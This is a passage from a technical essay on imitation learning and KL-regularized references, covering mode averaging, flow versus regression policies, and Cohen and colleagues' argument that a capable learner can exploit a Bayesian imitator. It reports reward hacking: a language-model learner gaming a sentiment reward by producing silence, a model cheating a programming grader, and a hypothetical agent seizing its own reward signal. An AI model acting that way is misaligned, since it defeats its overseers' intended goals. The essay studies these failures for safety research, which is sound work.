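$$Q_H(s,u) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \phi^u(\cdot|s)}\left[Q^{b}(s,a)\right],$$

where $\phi^u$ is the component and $Q^b$ estimates the value of an action if the demonstrators' behavior follows it. LOM keeps the component with the highest score, samples actions from it and trains a Gaussian policy on them, giving better actions more weight.

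This works well on the steering example. The mixture captures both turns, the scores determine which one to keep, and the final Gaussian fits a target with a single mode, so it doesn't average the two turns. If the values are exact, the best component can't be worse than the demonstrators' mix of components, because a maximum is never below an average. This is the core of the paper's guarantee that the selected policy is at least as good as the behavior policy.

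The main experiments on separate modes used a robot arm and expert demonstrations toward four goals, one of which paid twice as much as the others. On the simplest task, reaching a goal, the average scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloning with one Gaussian | 14.3 |
| Cloning with a mixture | 17.1 |
| Advantage-weighted cloning with one Gaussian (AWAC) | 32.4 |
| Advantage-weighted variational autoencoder | 40.8 |
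| Advantage-weighted generative adversarial network | 42.3 |
| LOM | 47.2 |

Modeling the modes without choosing between them gained less than three points. This suggests that choosing a mode matters more than reproducing all of them faithfully, at least when one mode is clearly better. But the weighted generative models got most of LOM's gain without choosing a single mode, and LOM itself starts by fitting the whole mixture.

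Because LOM uses a mixture, it is also sensitive to the number of components, $M$. On standard locomotion data, it had the best score on 12 of 15 datasets, with $M$ chosen from five values.

LOM chooses a mode using a value estimate, but an error in that estimate is usually less dangerous here than in the gap. If LOM overestimates the value of the left turn, the car takes a slower route that somebody has demonstrated. A more systematic problem is that $Q^b$ values each action as if the car will continue as the demonstrators did. Suppose the left turn is worth 6, and the right turn leads to a fork where half the drivers choose a branch worth 10 and half choose a branch worth 0. $Q^b$ values the right turn at 5, so LOM chooses left, although turning right and taking the better branch would be worth 10. The guarantee still holds, since it is only a guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrators.

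Choosing between left and right separately in each state can again produce actions in the gap between them. If the estimates favor left in one state and right in a nearly identical one, a network whose output changes smoothly with the state must output "straight ahead" for some state in between.

Committing to one mode also discards alternatives that may be useful later. If a parked truck blocks the left side on race day, a policy trained only on left turns has learned no alternative. LOM's mixture still contains the right turn, so LOM could switch to it, but only with a value function that takes the truck into account. Xu and colleagues keep the alternatives available by giving the policy fresh samples from the demonstrators' model at every decision, which requires extra computation and can slow the robot's reactions.

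## The case that demonstrations are seldom multimodal enough to matter

Both remedies so far, a richer reference and a looser constraint, take extra work that helps only if averaging happens. The best evidence that it seldom does comes from robot imitation, where many researchers had attributed the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to represent several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* and rejected it.

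### Regression and flow on the same network

Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a modern network and the regression policy a simpler one. Pan and colleagues used the same network for both. To turn a flow policy's network into a regression policy, they fixed its noise and time inputs at zero and trained it to output the action in one step. They compared the two on 28 benchmarks, whose inputs ranged from object positions to camera images and language instructions. They tried three architectures on most benchmarks, and for a large multi-task benchmark they fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a pretrained robot model.

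Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 on some tasks where the policy receives the state directly, with each method at its best architecture and checkpoint.

| Task | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block to a target) | 98 | 95 |
| Kitchen (four chores in any order) | 100 | 98 |
| Square, demonstrators of mixed skill | 90 | 94 |
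| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 88 | 68 |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 52 | 28 |
| Tool-Hang (very precise positioning) | 86 | 68 |

Push-T and Kitchen are standard examples of multimodal tasks, since the robot can go around either side of the block in Push-T and do the chores in different orders in Kitchen. Regression does almost as well as flow on both. The large gaps are on Tool-Hang and Transport, which Pan and colleagues class as high-precision tasks. But when the policies used camera images instead, regression beat flow on Transport with skilled demonstrators, 94 to 84.

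An older result, reported in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), fits the same pattern. An energy-based policy, which can represent several modes, succeeded 83.3% of the time at an insertion task with a 1 mm tolerance, compared with 6.7% for regression. Because the tolerance is so small, the result can't show whether modes or precision caused the difference, though the survey cites it as evidence for modeling multimodal behavior.

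### Looking for modes in the trained policies

Pan and colleagues then ran three tests for modes. In the first, they sampled many actions from flow policies in states chosen for their ambiguity. In Push-T, the robot was on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good. In Kitchen, it hadn't started any chore. In Tool-Hang, it was about to insert a part, a point where human demonstrators pause for varying lengths. The actions formed a single cluster in each case, and in Push-T every sampled path went to the same side.

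The second test replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. This would almost always make the racing driver crash into the obstacle. On the robot tasks, scores fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

For the third test, Pan and colleagues removed multimodality from the data. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, kept the successful runs and trained new policies on those recordings, so that each state had exactly one correct action. Flow still scored higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. On the original human data it had scored 0.78 to 0.58, so more than half of the gap disappeared. They accept that "hidden" multimodality may explain some of the difference, but not all.

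Another of their experiments suggests that even that concession goes too far. Using smaller networks on Tool-Hang, they compared human data, deterministic data and data from a policy that they occasionally delayed to create extra modes. Averaged over three architectures, flow's lead at the best checkpoints was 25 points on the human data, 17 on the deterministic data and 13 on the delayed data. If averaging were the main problem, the lead should have been larger on the delayed data than on the deterministic data.

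One weakness of the first two tests is that they examine the trained policy, which may have fewer modes than the people it copied. Pan and colleagues suggest it could have fewer because the data are too sparse for two demonstrators to disagree in the same state. A Kitchen state can have 30 dimensions, so a grid with just two points per dimension has over a billion points, while the dataset has only 566 demonstrations. A network can therefore fit "left" in one state and "right" in a slightly different one without averaging them.

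A policy with one action per state can still show varied behavior. Over 1,000 Kitchen runs, the regression policy completed the chores in about as many different orders as the flow policy did, because small differences between runs were enough to change the order.

A network can fit every demonstration and still be unsafe in the states between them. Suppose that recorded states lie along a line, each driver picks a side at random, and the network interpolates linearly between neighboring recorded actions. Half of all neighboring pairs then disagree, and between two that disagree, about 70% of states get an action in the gap between the two sides. So about 35% of all states get such an action, however many demonstrations there are. Real networks with many inputs may not interpolate this way, and the benchmark scores suggest that such actions are either rare or harmless on these tasks.

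### Repeated steps and training noise

If modes don't explain flow's advantage on precise tasks, the sharper reactions to small changes in the state that many steps can allow don't seem to explain it either. Pan and colleagues nudged the robot into nearby states and found that regression was more sensitive than flow on all three tasks (1.71 to 1.41 on Tool-Hang, for example). They also prove that if the actions in each state follow a Gaussian with variance $1/\kappa$, an exact flow policy can be at most $\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}$ times as sensitive to the state as its velocity network, which is a factor of 1.005 for a variance of 0.01.

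Their own explanation is *supervised iterative computation* combined with noise. The policy produces its action in several steps, training gives each step its own target, and noise added during training teaches later steps to correct imperfect earlier ones. To test this, they built a *minimal iterative policy* with only two steps. Its network $f$ learns by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|f(s, 0, 0) - a\right\|^2 + \left\|f(s,\, 0.9a + 0.1z,\, 0.9) - a\right\|^2\right],$$

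where $z$ is Gaussian noise and the last input tells the network which step it is on. To act, the policy makes a first guess $\hat a_0 = f(s,0,0)$ and then outputs $f(s, 0.9\,\hat a_0, 0.9)$, with no randomness.

The two-step policy succeeded 80% of the time on Tool-Hang, averaged over three architectures. Removing either the noise or the second step lowered its success rate to 54%. Keeping both but giving the first step no target of its own lowered it to 42%. On the hardest group of multi-task benchmarks, the two-step policy scored 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. It was less reliable with one architecture on the image version of Square, where its best checkpoint scored 90% but its last five averaged 4%.

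The two-step policy would steer the racing driver straight into the obstacle. Its best first guess is the mean, 0. An input of 0 doesn't indicate whether to turn left or right, so the second step's best output is also 0. Yet this policy matches flow on nearly all of these benchmarks, which is good evidence that the benchmarks seldom require a choice between modes.

It is still unclear why the combination works. Flow, regression and the two-step policy had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. With one architecture, going from one flow step to nine raised success on Tool-Hang from 6% to 68%, while the held-out error barely changed. Pan and colleagues found that in states slightly off the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies produce actions closer to combinations of the actions experts took in nearby states than regression does. They have no explanation for this difference.

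### Counting modes in the data

Datres and colleagues looked for modes in the demonstrations instead of in trained policies. Their estimator starts from a recorded state, finds the most similar state in every other demonstration of the same task, and discards any beyond a fixed radius. It then collects the 10 or 30 actions that follow each remaining state. These sequences may differ because the demonstrators made different choices or because the states aren't quite the same.

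To separate the two causes, the estimator compresses each sequence to two numbers and fits a Gaussian mixture to states and actions together. It uses the mixture to compute the distribution of actions at the original state. It then draws 4,096 samples from that distribution, moves each one uphill to a peak in the density, and counts the peaks reached by at least 2.5% of the samples.

On four synthetic navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. This check used only the first state of each demonstration, where every route is still open, so it was easier than detecting where behaviors diverge partway through a robot recording. The table lists the average number of modes per state in the robot datasets.

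| Dataset | Next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (130 tasks with language instructions) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World (varied manipulation tasks) | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| UR3 BlockPush (push two blocks) | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real surgical robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

In the simulated datasets, most states have one mode. But an average can hide important states that have more. If one state in 50 has an obstacle that drivers can pass on either side, the average is only 1.02, even though every car has to get past the obstacle. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at branching points. The estimate also depends on having enough neighbors. With a smaller radius, Kitchen's count drops to exactly 1.00, possibly because too few nearby demonstrations remain to reveal a second mode.

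The number of modes usually grows with the length of the predicted sequence because different choices take time to show. Two drivers who will pass an obstacle on opposite sides may steer almost identically for the first tenth of a second. Predicting 30 actions at once can therefore involve modes that are absent when predicting one. Push-T is an exception, since its number of modes falls to almost exactly one as the sequence gets longer. Yet when Datres and colleagues had policies predict 30 Push-T actions and carry out all of them before taking a new observation, regression scored 0.33 and flow 0.62, so long sequences evidently also hurt regression for reasons other than multimodality.

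They also trained regression and several generative policies on these datasets. On UR3 BlockPush, regression pushed an average of 1.99 of the two blocks into place, compared with 1.61 for flow at its best checkpoint. The regression policy also used the possible orders almost equally often. On Meta-World it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the best latent-variable policy and 34% for flow. Flow did better on Push-T (0.83 to 0.72) and much better on Kitchen from images. Across these tasks, a policy's ability to represent several modes is a poor predictor of how well it performs.

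### A task where averaging fails completely

In the tissue-grasping task, the robot can grasp in two valid ways and must avoid a delicate region. Datres and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on the real robot.

| Policy | Uses both modes? | Grasps in the forbidden region | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No, averages them | 20 | 0 |
| Flow | Yes, equally | 1 | 19 |
| Latent-variable, KL-regularized | Yes | 2 | 17 |
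| Latent-variable, Sinkhorn-regularized | No, picks one | 2 | 17 |
| Latent-variable, MMD-regularized | Yes, almost equally | 3 | 13 |

Regression failed every time by grasping in the wrong place. The policy in the fourth row collapsed to a single mode during training but still succeeded in 85% of its runs, while another policy that used both modes almost equally succeeded in only 65%. With 20 runs each, the differences between generative policies are weak evidence, but the contrast with regression isn't. The robot had to stay out of the gap but didn't have to cover both modes, which supports methods like LOM that deliberately choose one.

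Pan and colleagues' sparsity argument may explain why averaging appeared here. The tissue policies receive only four numbers as input, so the demonstrations lie close together and contain different actions for nearly the same states. The small input can't be the whole explanation, since regression did very well on UR3 BlockPush, where the policy receives six numbers.

### Noise only at the ambiguous points

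If modes are rare but sometimes decisive, a policy could be random only where it needs to be. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, build a flow policy on this idea. Instead of starting from pure noise $\epsilon$, it starts from a blend of noise and the robot's own recent actions:

$$a_{\text{start}} = (1-w)\,a_{\text{past}} + w\,\epsilon.$$

A small network computes the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, from the current observation, separately for each action dimension. When $w$ is near zero, the policy is almost deterministic and needs only one step. When $w$ is near one, it behaves like an ordinary flow policy and takes up to ten steps.

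Without an extra loss, training would push $w$ toward zero, since recent actions are a better starting point than noise. For each recorded moment, the method finds the 20 others with the most similar past actions and measures how much their next actions differ. The extra loss penalizes the policy if its starting points are less spread out than these next actions. Because the loss depends on spread and not on whether the actions form separate modes, one broad cluster can require as much noise as two narrow ones.

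Jia and colleagues tested MARS on tasks they had deliberately made multimodal, such as picking up a cup by its rim or its handle from the same starting positions. In simulation, a deterministic policy sometimes learned fastest and sometimes failed entirely on the same multimodal task. On four real-robot tasks, MARS had an average success rate 16.67% higher than ordinary flow, though with only 10 or 20 runs per task. It needed about 5 milliseconds per decision instead of 28.

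MARS also did well on a task with no strategic choices. After 100 rounds of training on simulated cube stacking, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the deterministic policy and 58% for a flow policy on a similar network. Jia and colleagues think that a little randomness helps absorb small variations between demonstrations. That fits Pan and colleagues' finding that noise can be useful for reasons other than representing multiple modes.

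### Successful imitation and usable references

The benchmarks may not be representative, because their tasks usually have a fixed goal, which removes many choices. Machado and Antonelo trained driving policies for city streets without giving them a route, so either a left or a right turn could be correct for similar views. Their diffusion policy could express both decisions but drove inconsistently, so they added a regression signal during training and kept the random output. These imitation benchmarks also don't cover offline reinforcement learning, which often uses data from several different policies.

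The way researchers record demonstrations can also hide modes. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that a standard dataset holds one action for each observation. Such data are consistent with both a demonstrator who chooses at random and one who always acts the same way in a given state but switches sharply between states.

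One study trained diffusion policies on a task with four valid clusters of actions. When the training data had 1,000 observations with one action each, the policy used only one cluster at any observation in that data, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. When the data had 10 observations with 100 actions each, the policy used all four clusters evenly. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough. A policy that uses only one cluster may therefore have learned from a demonstrator who used all four.

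For a robot that only has to complete a task, this hardly matters, because one good action is enough. A reference policy must also assign sensible probabilities to actions that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't in that recording. Suppose a clone has memorized a left turn at the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It passes the obstacle every time and would score perfectly on a benchmark. As the reference, it gives a learner that always turns right a penalty of 200 nats, although half of all drivers turn right. A reference with both modes gives a penalty of 0.69 nats. The 200-nat penalty misrepresents the demonstrators even though the clone hasn't averaged their behaviors.

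## The case that even a faithful imitator is too weak an anchor

Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty toward the reference can't be relied on to control a capable learner, even if the reference can represent any pattern of behavior, has learned from every recording, and divides its probability according to the evidence where the recordings leave doubt. The problem arises in situations that no demonstrator has faced.

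Suppose every recording comes from a dry road, and then it snows. One hypothesis is that the drivers brake before bends in all weather. Another is that they brake before bends on dry roads but take them at full speed on snow. The second is implausible, but it predicted every recorded action as well as the first, so a careful imitator can't rule it out and might give it a weight of, say, one in 1,024.

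A learner rewarded for speed now takes a snowy bend at full speed, which incurs a penalty of $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.9 nats. But the imitator predicts each action from everything that has happened so far, including the learner's own actions. After one snowy bend at full speed, only the silly hypothesis still fits, so the imitator predicts full speed on every later snowy bend, and those bends add no penalty. The total penalty for two hundred snowy bends is therefore 6.9 nats. It would be about 1,386 nats if the imitator treated each bend as an independent event with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

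### The theorem

The imitator in the proof is *Bayesian*. It holds a collection of candidate models $\nu$ and weights each by its prior plausibility and by how well it has predicted the demonstrators. After a history $h$, its probability for action $a$ is

$$\xi(a|h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu|h)\, \nu(a|h),$$

where $w(\nu|h)$ is the current weight of $\nu$. Cohen and colleagues let the collection contain essentially every model that a computer program can express, with a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a program $\ell$ bits long. This is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of prediction that favors simple explanations and rules out nothing computable in advance.

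Theorem 1 says, roughly, that whenever something happens for the first time, there is a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward from then on and stays close to the imitator in KL. More exactly, take any utility function $U$, any event $E$ that first occurs now, and any target $v$ below the best achievable value. Then some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \;\text{ bits}.$$

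One bit is 0.69 nats. The divergence covers all the learner's remaining actions together, for whatever observations make it largest. $K$ is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that does a given job:

- $K(U)$ is the length of a program that computes the utility. If utility is the sum of the rewards, this is very short.
- $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognizes the event. "Snow on the road" is simple, while one particular pattern of drifts is not.
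- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of a program for one number, the target times the probability the imitator gave to the history. The proof's search for a good policy needs this number to know when to stop. Since $v$ is free, one can choose it to make the number simple, perhaps by aiming a little lower.
- $d$ covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. It is the same for every event and every length of life.

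The proof generalizes the snow example. For each candidate program, construct a twin that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then switches to the reward-seeking policy $\pi$. The twin needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side of the bound, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Because $E$ has never occurred, the two have made the same predictions, and no data can have changed that ratio. The twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and for every sequence of future actions,

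$$\xi(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi(\text{actions}).$$

Taking logarithms gives a divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits. For $\Delta = 20$, that is 13.9 nats, regardless of how many actions the learner has left. The learner can also copy the imitator until something new happens, adding no divergence, and then diverge by the full permitted amount at once.

The theorem matters when the reward is flawed and the designers would reject the policies that score highest. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal, which no human demonstrator would have done.

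### More data, and a different distance

The bound doesn't contain the number of demonstrations. More data can help only by covering simple events that the demonstrations had lacked. For example, one recorded winter would eliminate the hypothesis about snow. The simplest events still missing are then more complex, and exploiting them requires a larger divergence from the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching a given time step is itself a new event, and even a very late step, such as step $10^{100}$, can take very few bits to describe. But the proof assumes an unlimited future, and no car will run for that many steps. For ordinary lifetimes, better evidence comes from Cohen and colleagues' comparison with self-driving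 cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Total variation is a less safe measure than KL, even though it obeys the triangle inequality and KL does not, and even when the reference is the demonstrators' exact policy. Suppose the value function overrates steering at the obstacle and the constraint allows a total variation of 0.05. The policy that maximizes this value function moves 5% of the probability from the turns to steering at the obstacle. Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that, in general, the only actions that become more likely are those that the flawed utility ranks highest. Reverse KL to the true policy would forbid steering at the obstacle, because the drivers give it zero probability.

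### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base language model that only predicts text. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the learner a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

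An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. At low settings, it stopped restraining the learner once the learner had found a high-reward strategy, and at high settings the learner learned nothing. The researchers instead built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three learners with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat learners because it had learned too little.

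With a budget of 20 nats, the learner learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so a long exchange of silences earns reward steadily. The learner used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted that the silence would continue. The learner also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

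Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers' lines in pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

They then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small divergence per token therefore provides little protection in a long conversation.

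A strategy that adds 10 nats of divergence from the reference has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the learner was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitates them. But this is a guess, since nobody measured how often such conversations occur in the data, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts that could show the same pattern.

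The experiment shows a learner accepting a one-time penalty to push an imitator into a simple pattern, in this case silence. This is the central step of the proof. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that the highest-reward policies are generally simple, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal.

### How this differs from averaging

A Gaussian clone puts 51% of its samples in the gap between the two turns because no single Gaussian fits the demonstrations better. Even unlimited data wouldn't fix this, and the failure occurs in a state that the drivers met all the time. A Bayesian imitator whose candidate models include mixtures would soon learn both turns and put almost no probability between them. The probability it still misplaces comes from situations where the data don't settle which candidate is right. A richer model therefore fixes the averaging but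 not this remaining uncertainty, and could even make the uncertainty a little worse by adding odd hypotheses that fit the recordings.

Both failures come from the same asymmetry in KL. Cloning barely discourages the clone from putting probability on actions the demonstrators never took, and the penalty then holds the learner to the clone, errors included. The failures differ in how much the learner has to search. The penalty from an averaged reference is already lowest in the gap between the demonstrated behaviors. An uncertain imitator makes the penalty for the bad action high at first, so only a learner that plans far enough ahead will find that the action's benefit outweighs it.

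### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a reference that underestimates probabilities when it is unsure. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Rank the candidate models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The imitator's probability for an action is the lowest that any of these top models gives:

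$$\nu_\tau(a|h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{top models}} \nu(a|h).$$

When the top models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. The imitator defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

At the first snowy bend, one top model predicts braking and the other predicts driving flat out. The minimum probability across the two models is zero for each action, so the imitator queries the driver. The driver brakes, which rules out the model that predicted driving flat out, and the imitator doesn't need to ask about this again. At the familiar obstacle, every surviving model gives left and right half the probability each, so the imitator doesn't need to ask. This imitator can distinguish two demonstrated behaviors from uncertainty about what the demonstrators would do.

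Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper shows what the learner gains. If the true behavior policy $\pi_b$ is among the top models, then $\nu_\tau(a|h) \le \pi_b(a|h)$ for every action. A smaller probability in the reference means a larger penalty, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\tau).$$

Any policy within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is within the same divergence of the demonstrators. An ordinary clone can't guarantee this. In particular, the cautious imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrators never take, so no finite limit on divergence allows that action.

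The truth stays among the top models with probability at least $1 - \tau/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. With $w = 10^{-6}$ and $\tau = 10^{-8}$, that is 99%. The price is the number of questions. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal A|\, \tau^{-3}\left(24/w + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so questions must eventually become rare. But for three actions and the values above, the bound is about $7 \times 10^{31}$, which is too large to guarantee that this happens within a human lifetime.

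Actual behavior can be far better. In a toy problem, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times, roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

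The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the candidate models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. If every candidate is a single Gaussian, then with enough data all the top models wrongly agree that the drivers steer at the obstacle. The minimum across those models is therefore high there, and the imitator heads for the obstacle without asking for help, because its caution only guards against disagreement among the models.

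Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. The obvious approach is to use an ensemble of separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, searching for cautious but plausible hypotheses, and also leaves open whether it can be used in practice.

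Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the reference policy in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of $-L$, a large loss, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own optimizing never triggers a simple kind of unsafe event before a mentor does. This agent, too, is idealized, and no computer can run it exactly.

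### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't use KL. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it approaches ordinary maximization over the actions in that distribution.

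Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the key property. If $D$ is the base distribution and $Q_q$ the quantilizer, then for every action

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Throwing away the bottom $1-q$ of the probability and rescaling the rest multiplies what remains by $1/q$. So if actions carry hidden costs that are never negative, the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example that picking from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. Among strategies that keep to such a limit, quantilizing gets the most expected utility.

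A KL limit constrains rare actions less tightly than a quantilizer does, because it restricts only an average. Raising one action's probability from one in a million to 10% makes it 100,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has $q \approx 0.35$ and makes no action more than 2.9 times more likely.

But the cap is relative to the base, and in practice the base is a learned model. Suppose steering further right is better and $q = 0.5$. Quantilizing the true mixture gives exactly the drivers who turn right, with 0.1% of samples in the gap. Quantilizing the averaged Gaussian gives its right half, with 51% of samples in the gap, as before. With $q = 0.1$, the samples leave the gap but all lie beyond 1.29, further right than nearly any driver steered. And if the value function overrates the gap, $q = 0.5$ lets the learner go there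 every time. The cap holds in all these cases, but it no longer limits anything that matters, since at $q = 0.5$ it allows twice 51% of samples in the gap, which is more than 100%.

Carey pointed out that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution, and tested how learned quantilizers perform without that distribution. In three simulated tasks, the agents received a flawed reward, such as how far a hopping robot leaned forward instead of how well it moved. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including the only one where the theory offered a guarantee.

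The hopping robot succeeded even though its policy averaged over possible movements. Each joint could move by −1, 0 or +1, and the robot carried out the expected value of the predicted movement, so a model evenly split between −1 and +1 would have kept the joint still. Averaging evidently did little harm in this case.

Repeated use also weakens the cap. Applying $q = 0.1$ separately to three decisions in a row can make a particular sequence 1,000 times more likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that a quantilizer built on a generative model becomes more dangerous roughly in proportion to its power, and that it uses a lot of computation for the benefit it brings.

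### How much the theory says about practice

Cohen and colleagues answer the easiest objection to Theorem 1, that nobody runs Solomonoff induction, by arguing that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of very careful, open-minded reasoning. They conclude that its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

A harder objection is that the proof accounts for a program's length but not its running time. "Search all policies for one with high reward" is short to write down but infeasible to run. A real network can't give much weight to a planner far more capable than itself, because it couldn't compute what that planner would do next, but it can easily give weight to silence. So I expect real imitators to be vulnerable first to simple patterns that take little computation, as in the experiment, and much later, if at all, to brilliant strategies.

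Some readers think the remedy gives up too much. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what its demonstrators couldn't. Another argued that people can judge results they couldn't produce themselves, such as a cure for malaria reached by steps no human would have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, since they aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, rather than the best possible.

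KL penalties do help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. How much the penalty helps depends on the size of the reward's errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a base model that rarely produces bad outputs, which the reward overrates by a margin $\gamma$. If 0.5% of the base model's outputs are bad, that share rises under the optimal policy for a penalty of weight $\alpha$ to 3.6% when $\gamma = 2\alpha$, 43% when $\gamma = 5\alpha$ and 99% when $\gamma = 10\alpha$.

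A larger $\alpha$ prevents this but also prevents learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a small language model trained on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8% of the time. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training.

Correcting the reward can avoid that trade-off. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, policies did better without any KL penalty when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead use a limited number of expert labels on outputs that the model might produce often after optimization, including ones that the base model rarely produces. In their experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the reward with these labels reduced cheating, but using labels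 on the base model's typical outputs did not.

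## Whether richer models keep probability out of the gap

A diffusion or latent-variable model can represent both turns at the obstacle, but it improves the reference only if it separates them after training. The trained model may lose one of the turns, or it may learn both and still produce some actions in between. In-between actions appear because most generative policies convert random noise into actions through a continuous map. The probability that such a map puts in the gap is its *bridge mass*.

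Datres and colleagues prove limits on how well latent-variable, flow and diffusion policies can separate modes. They tested these limits on the four synthetic navigation tasks they had used to check their mode counts, each with 1,000 demonstrations. Circle has two ways around the obstacles, Sequential has two binary choices in a row, giving four routes, and Radial and Corridor have 16 routes each. The policy receives one image of the start, outputs the whole 60-point path, and cannot correct it later. Regression averaged the routes and failed in every run on all four tasks.

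### The information a latent variable needs

In a variational autoencoder, the latent variable $z$ has to tell the decoder which route to reconstruct. Suppose a state has $K$ modes and the decoder puts the action in the wrong one with probability $\rho$. Datres and colleagues prove that

$$I(A;Z) \;\ge\; H(M) - H_b(\rho) - \rho \ln(K-1).$$

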